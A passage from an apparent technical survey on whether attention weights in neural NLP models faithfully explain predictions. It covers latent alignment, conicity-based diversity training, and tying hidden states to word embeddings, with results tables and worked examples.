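| Trained module without access to the word | 23.4 | 14.0 | 36.4 | 52.7 |
| Trained module with access to the word | 15.5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 41.2 |
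| GIZA++, a statistical aligner | 18.9 | 7.3 | 35.9 | 41.8 |

Giving the module the output word lowered its error by 4.0 to 11.5 points across the ten directions. Ordinary attention also gave much better alignments when Chatterjee and colleagues read its weights one step later, after the decoder had received the word as input. Some of the well-known mismatch between attention and word alignment therefore comes from reading the weights before the model has selected a word.

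The trained module shows, however, that alignment error can be halved without changing the model's reasoning. Chatterjee and colleagues froze the translation model and trained only the module, using as labels the late-read attention weights from both translation directions combined. On German to English, the error rate fell from 32.4 to 15.5 per cent. Agreement with bilingual annotators measures plausibility. It makes the alignments more useful for tasks such as inserting the correct technical term, which was the intended application, but it does not establish faithfulness.

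### Whether the selected state explains the word

Deng and colleagues based their evidence on likelihood, task scores and the alignments they inspected, and ran no permutation, adversarial or erasure tests. Small calculations still show what changing the objective can and cannot do under such tests.

Ordinary attention failed on the three-word text with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and nearly equal logits (2.0, 1.9, 2.1). A latent alignment model would average the probabilities 0.881, 0.870 and 0.891 and output 0.880. Swapping the first and third weights changes the output to 0.886, the same small change as before, because averaging predictions does not help when they are all alike. However, the posterior is (0.701, 0.198, 0.101), almost identical to the prior, so an analyst who compares the two can see that the output gives almost no information about which position generated it.

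An adversary can also change the weights without changing the prediction when two positions carry the same evidence. Suppose three states predict the correct word with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) both give 0.58, although their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.42 out of a maximum of 0.69. Using the posterior doesn't prevent this, since it puts 0.93 on the first position in one case and on the third in the other. Recurrent encoders readily produce such near-duplicates in neighbouring states.

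A more basic limit is that the alignment selects a hidden state, and the encoder has already mixed information from the surrounding words into it. Shankar and colleagues note in a footnote that attention to a single encoder state does not imply attention to a single input token. A posterior of 0.93 on the state at *waste* supports the claim that the model used that state, but does not show how much of the relevant information came from *waste* itself. None of the objectives above contains a term that would keep each word's information in the state at its position.

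Information can also bypass the alignment. At each step, the decoder in Deng and colleagues' translation model takes the previous step's weighted average of the hidden states as an additional input. The output layer therefore receives the selected state together with a decoder state that already contains blended source information from earlier steps, which the alignment does not account for. Wu and colleagues' model has no such feedback, because their exact sum requires a decoder state that does not depend on earlier attention. Adding the feedback also made results worse in their experiments. There is thus a stronger case that their alignments describe how the input reaches the output, at least at the level of hidden states, though they demonstrated the approach only on short strings.

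### Latent alignment in Transformers

Deng and colleagues doubted that their approach would scale to Transformers. By their count, the best translation models of 2018 made the equivalent of 150 attention queries for each word. If every query selected one position and later selections depended on earlier ones, a 20-word sentence would require a sum over $20^{150}$ combinations. Other obstacles they named were the need for soft attention as a baseline in training and for an inference network designed around the task in visual question answering.

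Later work mostly avoided the combinatorial problem by making one alignment latent and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In *Investigation of Transformer-based Latent Attention Models for Neural Machine Translation*, Bahar, Makarov and Ney (2020) averaged the attention weights over the heads of the last decoder layer and used the average as the prior. The output layer then combines the decoder state with one encoder state at a time, and the model sums the predictions for the six most probable positions. They trained on 5.9 million German-English and 14.1 million Chinese-English sentence pairs, far more than the IWSLT experiments used. They report slightly better translation on four WMT 2018 tasks, better alignments and more focused attention.

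Bahar and colleagues chose the last layer partly because later layers tend to attend to a wider variety of source positions, and partly because of a Chinese-to-English comparison of alignments taken from each of the six decoder layers. BLEU on the 2017 test set ranged from 23.4 with the first layer to 24.2 with the last two. More source information can also bypass the alignment than in the recurrent models, because the decoder state passes through six layers of ordinary attention to the source sentence before it is combined with the selected encoder state. The model could in principle take most of what it needs from the decoder state and still produce a tidy alignment.

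*Neural Machine Translation with Explicit Phrase Alignment* (2019) uses a latent variable that links whole phrases. The model is designed to let a user require a particular translation for a phrase, which is difficult when the only alignment available is a set of diffuse weights averaged over eight heads. It also slightly improves on a standard Transformer. Ma, Pino and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Multihead Attention*, extended monotonic attention to several heads for simultaneous translation, in which the system starts to translate before the source sentence is complete.

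A theoretical paper, *Attention* (2023), argues that Transformer attention is already an expectation over latent variables, which are the possible links between tokens. The softmax then gives the posterior probability of each link given the observed tokens. This formula fits a single attention layer, but a working Transformer averages vectors, and its later layers transform the result non-linearly before predicting a word. The final prediction therefore has the form $f(x, \mathbb{E}[z])$ again, with the averaging repeated at every layer, and the probability of the output word does not divide among the links as the 0.58 divided into 0.54 and 0.04.

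## Making the hidden states differ from one another

A latent alignment variable does not help when every hidden state predicts the same output. To fix this, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, kept ordinary soft attention but changed the encoder so that its hidden states would point in different directions.

Their argument is geometric. A weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one always lies between the vectors it combines. If the hidden states all lie in a narrow cone, the average stays in that cone and the output layer receives much the same input, whatever the weights are. A large weight on *waste* is then not evidence that *waste* produced the prediction.

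### Measuring the cone

Conicity is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean hidden state:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(\mathbf{H}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(\mathbf{h}_t, \bar{\mathbf{h}}), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{h}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_k.$$

Conicity equals 1 when all the hidden states point the same way. In the ordinary LSTMs that Mohankumar and colleagues trained, average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 depending on the dataset. Vectors with random directions in the same space gave 0.02 to 0.30.

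If every state has length one, conicity is the length of the mean state. For $T$ mutually perpendicular states that length is $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.25 for a text of 16 words and 0.02 for one of 2,500. The random vectors follow this pattern, and their conicity is 0.25 on the short sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 0.02 on the long discharge notes. The same conicity is therefore further from chance in a long text than in a short one.

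The encoder here is a left-to-right LSTM, unlike the BiLSTM of Jain and Wallace, so each state can contain information only about its own word and the earlier ones. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the states may be alike because each summarises the context instead of representing its own word.

### Two ways to spread the states

Their first remedy, the Orthogonal LSTM, changes the network itself. At each position an ordinary LSTM updates a memory cell and computes a candidate state $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_t$ from it. The Orthogonal LSTM then removes the part of the candidate that lies along the mean of the earlier states:

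$$\mathbf{s}_t = \sum_{i<t}\mathbf{h}_i, \qquad \mathbf{h}_t = \hat{\mathbf{h}}_t - \frac{\hat{\mathbf{h}}_t^\top \mathbf{s}_t}{\mathbf{s}_t^\top \mathbf{s}_t}\,\mathbf{s}_t.$$

The formula uses the sum of the earlier states, which has the same direction as their mean and so gives the same result.

Suppose the first state is (1, 0) and the second candidate is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.6). If the third candidate is (0.6, 0.6), the earlier states sum to (1, 0.6) and the subtraction leaves about (−0.11, 0.18). This vector is perpendicular to the sum but not to either of the earlier states. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, calls the update a Gram–Schmidt process, but that process is far stricter because it makes each vector perpendicular to every earlier one. In this two-dimensional example, it would reduce the third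 state to zero. With the 256-dimensional states that most of these models use, at most 256 states could be nonzero.

The milder constraint is enough to lower conicity to roughly the level of chance. When each new state is perpendicular to the running sum, the squared length of the final sum equals the sum of the squared lengths, so $T$ states of equal length would have a conicity of $1/\sqrt{T}$. On SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the Orthogonal LSTM's conicity was 0.27, the same as for random vectors. However, the update does not change the memory cell, so the network still carries forward information about earlier words, which can enter a new state along any direction except the one removed.

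The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary network and adds conicity to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid \mathbf{P}, \mathbf{Q}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{conicity}(\mathbf{H}^P).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\mathbf{P}$ is the text that receives attention and $\mathbf{Q}$ is the question or second sentence, if the task has one. The paper describes the first term as a log-likelihood, although its printed formula omits the logarithm. The penalty applies only to $\mathbf{H}^P$, the states that attention averages. Its weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 on SNLI, 0.2 on a set of questions about CNN news articles and 0.5 on everything else.

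This penalty can push conicity below that of random vectors, which requires states that point in opposing directions and partly cancel out. On pairs of questions from Quora, the Diversity LSTM reached a conicity of 0.04, compared with 0.30 for random vectors and 0.33 for the Orthogonal LSTM.

### Directions that the output layer ignores

When hidden states are nearly identical, any attention weights give nearly the same average, but making the states differ does not guarantee that the weights affect the output. For example, if the output layer has weights (1, 1), the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a logit of 1, so swapping their attention weights changes nothing. If the second state is (0.8, 0.6) instead, conicity rises from 0.71 to 0.95, but the logits are now 1 and 1.4. Changing the attention from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) then raises the output logit from 1.04 to 1.36, so attention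 affects the output only for the pair with higher conicity.

In general, swapping the attention weights of positions $i$ and $j$ changes the logit by

$$(\alpha_i - \alpha_j)\;\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_j - \mathbf{h}_i).$$

Making the hidden states differ makes attention more informative only if they differ along $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, the output layer's weight vector. A two-way classifier uses only this one direction in the 256-dimensional space, however diverse the states are in the other 255. Suppose that each state has the value 0.1 in the coordinate along $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, and that its remaining coordinates form a vector of length 0.5. If these remaining vectors sum to zero over the whole text, conicity is 0.20, which is what the Diversity LSTM reached on the sentiment sentences, but every state still produces the same logit.

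Conicity also does not depend on the lengths of the hidden states. The states (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) have a conicity of 1, the worst possible, but with output weights of (1, 1) their logits are 0.2 and 1.8.

Some hidden states can also remain identical despite the penalty. If six states in a ten-word text equal (1, 0) and four equal (−1, 0), conicity is only 0.2, yet an adversary could move all the attention from one of the six to another without affecting the output. Mohankumar and colleagues report no adversarial attention test, so it is unclear how much the attention in their trained models could be changed in this way.

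There is still reason to expect the penalty to help in practice. A component shared by all the states contributes equally to every logit. If the encoder stores its summary of the text in that component, penalising it should push the evidence into the parts that differ between positions, where attention can select it. But the network could also satisfy the penalty by making the states differ only in directions that don't affect the output, so only tests on trained models can show which happens.

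### What the change costs in accuracy

Mohankumar and colleagues count 12 datasets across four tasks: text classification, natural language inference, paraphrase detection and question answering, counting the three bAbI tasks as one dataset. bAbI is a collection of simple artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three supporting facts. For comparison, they also trained an attention-based network that processes each word without context. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with conicity after the slash, for six of the datasets.

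| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context (accuracy only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment sentences | 81.79 / 0.68 | 79.95 / 0.20 | 80.05 / 0.28 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 / 0.69 | 88.54 / 0.08 | 88.71 / 0.18 | 88.29 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 / 0.61 | 91.99 / 0.08 | 87.05 / 0.12 | 85.39 |
| SNLI | 78.23 / 0.56 | 76.96 / 0.12 | 76.46 / 0.27 | 75.35 |
| bAbI, two facts | 40.10 / 0.48 | 40.20 / 0.05 | 56.10 / 0.21 | 33.20 |
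| CNN questions | 63.07 / 0.45 | 58.19 / 0.06 | 54.30 / 0.07 | 37.40 |

The Diversity LSTM scored within two points of the ordinary LSTM on most tasks. Its largest loss was on the CNN questions, where accuracy fell from 63.07 to 58.19 per cent. The Orthogonal LSTM's results varied more. It lost almost nine points on CNN and five on diabetes, but gained 16 on the bAbI task with two supporting facts.

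Mohankumar and colleagues say that both models perform significantly better than the network without context. This is clearly true for question answering, but on the sentiment sentences the Diversity LSTM did marginally worse than that network, and on IMDB it was only a quarter of a point better. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, had already found that attention is a much better explanation without the recurrent encoder. So on the two sentiment datasets, a developer who wants trustworthy heatmaps could drop the encoder and lose almost no performance compared with diversity training.

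### Erasure and permutation

When Mohankumar and colleagues ran the erasure test, the ordinary LSTM's decision on several datasets didn't change until a large fraction of the hidden states had been erased, as Serrano and Smith had observed. Both modified models changed their decisions after a much smaller fraction had been erased. Bastings and Filippova cite this result in their review of attempts to improve attention.

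The pattern did not hold for every task. In paraphrase detection, flips came late, which Mohankumar and colleagues attribute to the need to consider the whole sentence. In question answering, the ordinary LSTM already flipped quickly because it attended to the answer words and could not give the answer without their hidden states.

The speed of decision flips is a generous measure on its own. With a two-way linear output, a decision can flip only if at least one remaining state has a logit of the opposite sign. The conicity penalty favours states that point in opposing directions, so it may make flips easier in any order of removal. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore needed a random order for comparison, which they plotted beside the attention order. They did not compare attention with a gradient-based order, which had outperformed it in Serrano and Smith's experiments.

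The permutation test addresses the counterexample more directly because it shuffles the attention weights and passes the resulting average through the real output layer. Shuffling changed the output significantly in the Diversity and Orthogonal LSTMs, but on several datasets it barely changed the ordinary LSTM's output. So in these trained models, the added diversity included directions that affect the output, though the test still concerns hidden states rather than words.

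### Attention on the words that suffice

One of their experiments does intervene on the input words. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network, a rationale generator, to pick a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. For a chosen set $\mathbf{Z}$, the generator's reward is

$$R = p(y \mid \mathbf{Z}) - c\,\lVert\mathbf{Z}\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\mathbf{Z}\rVert$ is the length of the rationale and $c$ sets the penalty per unit of length. The generator learned by REINFORCE, the same estimator that Deng and colleagues used for sampled alignments. Predictions from the rationales alone came within 5 per cent of the accuracy on full texts. The researchers then added up the attention that each classifier gave to the words in its own rationales.

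| Dataset | Attention on rationale (%), ordinary | Attention on rationale (%), Diversity | Rationale's share of words (%), ordinary | Rationale's share of words (%), Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment sentences | 34.8 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 17.5 |
| IMDB | 47.2 | 76.1 | 21.7 | 16.9 |
| Yelp | 43.8 | 57.4 | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Amazon | 34.6 | 39.6 | 16.2 | 24.0 |
| Anaemia | 61.1 | 73.9 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
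| Diabetes | 74.2 | 82.5 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| Hockey and baseball | 62.7 | 88.4 | 21.5 | 17.3 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 28.4 | 76.4 | 22.5 | 30.6 |

Attention on the rationale rose on all eight classification datasets, by 53.5 per cent on average. The 169 per cent increase on the tweets raises that average. On half of the datasets, the increase was 31 per cent or less.

Rationale length also matters, because equal weights would put 24 per cent of the attention on a rationale that covers 24 per cent of the words. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* describes the Diversity LSTM's rationales as shorter, which is true of five datasets out of eight. On the Amazon reviews, the rationale grew by almost half while the attention on it grew by only a seventh, so attention per rationale word fell. It also fell slightly on anaemia. On the other six datasets, attention became more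 concentrated on the words that suffice for the prediction, and on the sentiment sentences and IMDB it did so while the rationales shrank. This is the paper's best evidence that diversity training improves attention over words and not only over states.

### Agreement with gradients

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients using Kendall's $\tau$. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, because the order of the many unimportant words adds noise to a rank correlation. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate the difference with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two explanations give *great* by far the highest score but rank the other six words, which all score near zero, in opposite orders. Kendall's $\tau$ is −0.43 and Pearson's correlation is 0.99. The example also shows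 that Pearson's correlation can be lenient, since a single dominant word produces almost perfect agreement.

The correlation between attention and gradients was on average 64.8 per cent higher in the Diversity LSTM than in the ordinary LSTM. Much of this increase comes from two datasets where the correlation was very low in the ordinary LSTM. It rose from 0.19 to 0.58 on the Quora pairs and from 0.16 to 0.70 on the bAbI task with two facts. The median increase was about 31 per cent. On IMDB, the correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.89.

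On SNLI, by contrast, the correlation with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The correlation with integrated gradients, a variant that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, fell from 0.38 to 0.26. On the tweets, Pearson's correlation improved, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights and the normalised gradient scores rose from 0.08 to 0.12, meaning the two distributions moved further apart.

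### Punctuation and human preference

In the ordinary LSTM, punctuation received 28.6 per cent of all attention on the Yelp reviews but made up only 11 per cent of the tokens. Diversity training cut its share of attention to 3.1 per cent. On the Quora pairs the share fell from 23.0 to 3.4 per cent. On Amazon it fell from 34.0 to 13.8 per cent, which was still more than punctuation's 10.5 per cent share of the tokens. Adjectives, which often decide the tone of a review, received 49 per cent more attention on average across the four sentiment datasets.

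Mohankumar and colleagues present this as an improvement in plausibility, but readers can easily mistake it for more than that. In a left-to-right LSTM, the state at the closing full stop is the first that can contain information about the whole sentence. A heavy weight there may correctly identify the state the model relied on, even though it doesn't show a reader which words mattered.

They also had fifteen in-house annotators, all computer science graduates, compare heatmaps from the two models on 200 test items from each of four datasets. The annotators saw the input, both heatmaps and both predictions. They chose which heatmap was better overall, which more completely covered the necessary words, and which better avoided unnecessary words, and could skip an item if they had no clear preference. Three annotators judged each item, and the majority decided. The figures are the percentages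 that preferred the Diversity LSTM.

| Dataset | Better overall | Covers necessary words | Avoids unnecessary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3 | 64.9 | 89.5 |
| SNLI | 62.2 | 67.7 | 61.1 |
| Quora pairs | 88.4 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| bAbI, one fact | 99.0 | 95.8 | 99.0 |

On Yelp, the advantage was greatest for avoiding unnecessary words, which fits the drop in attention to punctuation. On SNLI, people preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps even though its attention weights agreed less with gradients than the ordinary LSTM's did. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but the annotators judged how convincing the heatmaps looked and could not check which words the model had used.

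### Tests by other groups

Mohankumar and colleagues published their code. *[Re] Reproducibility study* (Bouwman, Li and colleagues, 2021) re-examined whether enforcing diversity in the hidden states improves transparency. The study appeared in ReScience C, a journal devoted to replications, and its code and reviews are public.

Jukić and colleagues tested whether the conicity penalty would also make saliency methods agree with one another. They reasoned that if the hidden states were entangled, a method that traces importance back from the output could have trouble telling the words apart. They chose the penalty over the Orthogonal LSTM because they considered it more efficient and stable, and applied it to a BiLSTM with attention and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The saliency methods were integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference input back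 through the network) and a variant of each based on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between pairs of methods.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, ordinary | BiLSTM, with penalty | DistilBERT, ordinary | DistilBERT, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Sentiment sentences | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
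| Question types | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Jukić and colleagues also tested a second penalty, and they conclude that such regularisation consistently improves agreement, but the results for the conicity penalty alone are uneven. With the BiLSTM, agreement rose sharply on two datasets and fell on IMDB. With DistilBERT, it rose on two datasets and hardly moved on the others. The original diagnosis concerned recurrent encoders, so a weaker effect on a transformer is not very surprising. The penalty lowered the BiLSTM's F1 by one to three points on every dataset, and DistilBERT's by three points on the subjectivity task only.

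These correlations do not test attention itself, and Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if most of the methods are close to the truth. They also found that, in models without a penalty, saliency methods agreed less on texts the model learned easily than on ambiguous ones. They suggest that an easy text contains many pieces of evidence, so several explanations could each account for the prediction. A review that calls a film both *dull* and a *waste* remains redundant however far apart any encoder makes the hidden states, so an adversary can still move attention between the two words.

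## Tying each hidden state to its own word

The conicity penalty pushes hidden states apart, but it does not require the state at *waste* to contain anything about *waste*. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) added that requirement in *Staying True to Your Word*. They argue that training a classifier on one label per text does not push it to keep information about each word at that word's position. The classifier can discard whatever does not help predict the label, and every hidden state can come to represent the text as a whole. The LSTM makes this worse, because its gates would have to stay fully open to preserve everything from the input.

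Tutek's doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (2022), continues this work and distinguishes two faults. Lateral information leakage occurs when information from neighbouring positions overpowers the word's own. Vertical information blockage occurs when the gates erase the word's information before it reaches the hidden state.

### Four ways to retain the word

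Write $\mathbf{x}_t$ for a word's embedding and $\mathbf{r}_t$ for the BiLSTM's output at that position. In the ordinary model, attention averages the states $\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{r}_t$. Two of the remedies put the embedding into the state directly, and Tutek and Šnajder treat them as baselines:

$$\text{concatenation: } \mathbf{h}_t = [\mathbf{r}_t ; \mathbf{x}_t], \qquad \text{residual connection: } \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{x}_t.$$

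The other two leave $\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{r}_t$ and add an auxiliary objective to the task loss:

$$\text{tying: } \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{x}_t\rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{masked language modelling: } \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}.$$

Tying penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding, with a strength $\delta$ between 1 and 30. The two vectors must have the same number of dimensions, so the BiLSTM has 150 units in each direction to match the 300-dimensional embeddings.

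BERT was pretrained on masked language modelling. The procedure selects 15 per cent of the words at random and masks most of them. The encoder processes the altered text, and the model must recover the original words from the hidden states at the selected positions. It scores each candidate word by the dot product of the hidden state with that word's embedding. The embeddings stay frozen, so the encoder can succeed only by producing hidden states that point towards the embeddings of the original words.

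The idea came from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019). *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* found that in a Transformer trained by masked language modelling, information about the input word declines through the lower layers and recovers in the top two. The paper suggests that the recovered information comes from other words in the context. This is a problem for the remedy because the encoder has no word to copy at a masked position and must infer one from its neighbours, so the objective rewards some of the information flow between positions that Tutek and Šnajder want to reduce.

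The per-position logits $z_t$ show why the remedies can differ in effect. For a residual connection or for tying,

$$z_t = \boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + \boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{x}_t).$$

The first term depends only on the word, and the second brings in the context. Tying limits the second term, but a residual connection does not. Suppose three words have logits of 0.3, 0 and −0.1 on their own, and the BiLSTM adds 2 at every position. With attention weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the output probability is 0.900, and swapping the first and third weights lowers it only to 0.877. Attention hardly matters here, even though each state contains a complete copy of its word's embedding. If the embedding is concatenated to the state, the output layer can also give it very little weight.

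Tying discourages the model from adding the same amount at every position. If context has to raise the overall logit by a fixed amount, the squared penalty is smallest when the shift at each position is proportional to its attention weight. In a 234-word review with half the attention on one word, the penalty for proportional shifts is less than 2 per cent of the penalty for equal shifts. Tying therefore discourages the model from storing the verdict in states with little attention weight. However, the solution with the smallest penalty may still place evidence from the whole review in one heavily weighted state, because the penalty is averaged over positions and a single state has little effect on the average in a long text.

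### Sensitivity to shuffled weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a model is not necessarily at fault if its predictions survive changes to its attention. Tutek and Šnajder partly agree, but they count it in favour of a model's interpretability if such changes do alter its predictions, because fewer alternative sets of attention weights could then support the same decision. They trained each model five times and measured how far its F1 score fell when they permuted the learned attention weights. The table gives F1 with learned additive attention, then the points lost after permutation.

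| Dataset | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masked language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment sentences | 84.2 / 5.0 | 83.7 / 4.7 | 83.5 / 18.0 | 82.8 / 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 / 3.9 | 95.9 / 2.6 | 95.0 / 14.6 | 95.2 / 6.6 |
| Hockey and baseball | 90.9 / 14.1 | 91.3 / 28.2 | 91.4 / 43.2 | 91.5 / 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 / 13.4 | 88.3 / 14.0 | 87.1 / 43.3 | 87.5 / 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 / 22.4 | 92.8 / 22.2 | 91.3 / 27.6 | 89.7 / 37.7 |

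Tying and masked language modelling made every model more sensitive to its attention weights, while concatenation made a clear difference only on the hockey and baseball posts. Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points, and masked language modelling by at most 2.7. Tutek and Šnajder left out the diabetes notes, where any change to the weights reduced F1 to zero even in the ordinary model.

The size of a drop in F1 depends partly on which class the model falls back on. With equal weights, the tied model's F1 on IMDB fell from 87.1 to 30.9, well below the 50 or so that random guessing would score on a balanced dataset, probably because the model labeled most reviews negative. If it had labeled every review positive, it would have scored about 67 without using any information from the reviews.

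Text length matters too. Tutek points out in the thesis that equal weights give each word in a text of $T$ words a share of $1/T$, so a decisive word keeps about 6 per cent of the attention in a 17-word sentence and 0.4 per cent in a 237-word review. He thinks this is why short texts show the smallest drops. It is therefore safer to compare models on one dataset than to compare results across datasets.

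F1 also stays the same when a model loses confidence but makes the same decision. The later experiments add the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, coded as 0 or 1. In *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability*, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) tested a wider range of recurrent networks and report that tying consistently improved faithfulness. They report average changes of −0.14 in F1 and +0.07 in Brier score.

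### Information in the states and information in the output

To find out whether the hidden states had retained their words, Tutek and Šnajder estimated mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is intractable to compute for continuous vectors, so they followed Voita and colleagues and replaced the vectors with cluster labels. They chose 1,000 words from the vocabulary, collected up to a million occurrences, and sorted the embeddings and the hidden states separately into 1,000 clusters each. If $a$ is the cluster of the embedding and $b$ the cluster of the hidden state, the estimate is

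$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

A word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so $a$ nearly identifies the word. The estimate therefore measures how well one can guess the word from its hidden state.

Their other measure averages $\sigma(z_t)$, the probability the model would output if position $t$ had all the attention, over the words of texts that the model classifies correctly. In a sentence they plot, almost every word in the ordinary model yields nearly the same confident prediction as the whole sentence. With tying, the probabilities for neutral words stay close to 0.5.

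A hidden state at a neutral word can support a confident prediction only if it contains information from elsewhere in the text, so Tutek and Šnajder treat a lower average per-token probability as evidence of less leakage between positions. Less leakage also explains the fragility, because few states could still support the prediction if attention moved to them. The table lists mutual information for the 1,000 most frequent words, followed by the average per-token probability. All results use additive attention.

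| Dataset | Ordinary | Residual | Tying | Masked language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment sentences | 2.32 / 0.712 | 5.06 / 0.685 | 4.87 / 0.586 | 3.66 / 0.630 |
| AG News | 1.94 / 0.887 | 5.47 / 0.822 | 4.08 / 0.615 | 3.85 / 0.695 |
| Hockey and baseball | 1.57 / 0.811 | 4.35 / 0.551 | 3.99 / 0.577 | 3.68 / 0.514 |
| IMDB | 2.46 / 0.625 | 5.00 / 0.609 | 5.19 / 0.533 | 3.73 / 0.562 |
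| Anaemia | 3.71 / 0.568 | 5.25 / 0.547 | 4.24 / 0.531 | 4.02 / 0.515 |

The residual model has the highest mutual information on every dataset except IMDB. Tutek and Šnajder omit its permutation results for lack of space but say that they were consistently comparable to those for concatenation, which barely changed sensitivity on four of the five datasets. So retaining the word is not enough to make predictions depend on attention. The per-token probabilities follow the permutation results more closely than mutual information does. The residual model's average is far below the ordinary model's only on the hockey and baseball posts, where concatenation also had its one clear effect. Unlike mutual information, which measures what the states contain, the per-token probability depends on how the output layer uses that content.

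The per-token average also has weaknesses. It can fall because the model has become less confident in general. It can hide variation between words, since an average of 0.5 can come from a text in which half the words give 0.9 and the other half 0.1. And it cannot show whether the evidence in a state that still supports a confident prediction came from that state's own word.

### Results that fit less well

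With dot-product attention, masked language modelling made the sentiment models less sensitive to permutation. They lost 5.4 points on the sentiment sentences, against 6.5 for the ordinary model, and 18.5 points on IMDB, against 22.9. Tying still made the models much more sensitive, with losses of 20.0 and 45.3 points.

These figures also depended on how the query was initialized. In the first experiments, dot-product attention always converged to equal weights, so no modification affected F1. Tutek and Šnajder fixed this by drawing the query's initial values from a standard normal distribution instead of using their software's default. Evidently, a model can seem insensitive to its attention merely because the query's initial values were too small.

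They also tried LSTMs with two and three layers, reusing the settings they had chosen for one layer. The table shows the F1 points lost after permutation with one, two and three layers.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Tying | Masked language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment sentences | 5.0 / 1.2 / 0.7 | 18.0 / 14.5 / 13.9 | 15.6 / 5.9 / 18.0 |
| AG News | 3.9 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 14.6 / 14.8 / 12.8 | 6.6 / 3.8 / 62.5 |
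| Hockey and baseball | 14.1 / 5.6 / 0.0 | 43.2 / 25.5 / 39.3 | 66.0 / 35.0 / 17.4 |
| IMDB | 13.4 / 3.8 / 1.4 | 43.3 / 41.1 / 21.3 | 26.5 / 21.7 / 84.5 |

The ordinary model became less sensitive to shuffled attention with every added layer. With three layers, shuffling its attention on the hockey and baseball posts didn't lower its performance at all. Tying kept much of its effect in deeper models, though on IMDB the drop in performance from shuffling halved between two layers and three. Masked language modelling gave erratic results, and Tutek and Šnajder advise caution about all these results until someone has tuned the deeper models properly. In the thesis's later experiments, tying likewise raised mutual information consistently, with little variation between runs, while masked language modelling gave inconsistent gains and varied a great deal.

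Tutek and Šnajder repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with a trained adversary, using Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the distance between attention weights. Moving the adversary's attention away from the model's generally reduced its prediction accuracy more when the model used masked language modelling than when it did not, apart from one outlier on the diabetes notes. This supports their case, but they treat it as weak evidence. An adversary that must copy a model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which may push it towards similar attention anyway. And without knowing which words are good explanations, one cannot tell whether distant weights are misleading or a second valid explanation.

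### Human relevance in the definition of faithfulness

Tutek and Šnajder make the usual definition of faithfulness more specific by imagining an oracle that divides each text into relevant and irrelevant words, as a human reader would. They call attention faithful if it puts all or most of its weight on the relevant words.

The oracle definition merges faithfulness with plausibility. It would make the heatmap that correctly highlights the critic Marsh's signature unfaithful. None of the main measurements uses the oracle, so the definition doesn't affect the F1 drops or the mutual information estimates. It does affect how one reads the plots of single sentences, where a person has to decide which words are neutral.

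Tutek's thesis separates the two properties and tests plausibility with a lexicon of 6,800 positive and negative words. The models were simple recurrent networks, GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and LSTMs with one to three layers. On average, the ordinary models gave the lexicon's words about 25 per cent of their attention on the sentiment sentences and 26 per cent on IMDB. Tying raised these shares to 38 and 46 per cent.

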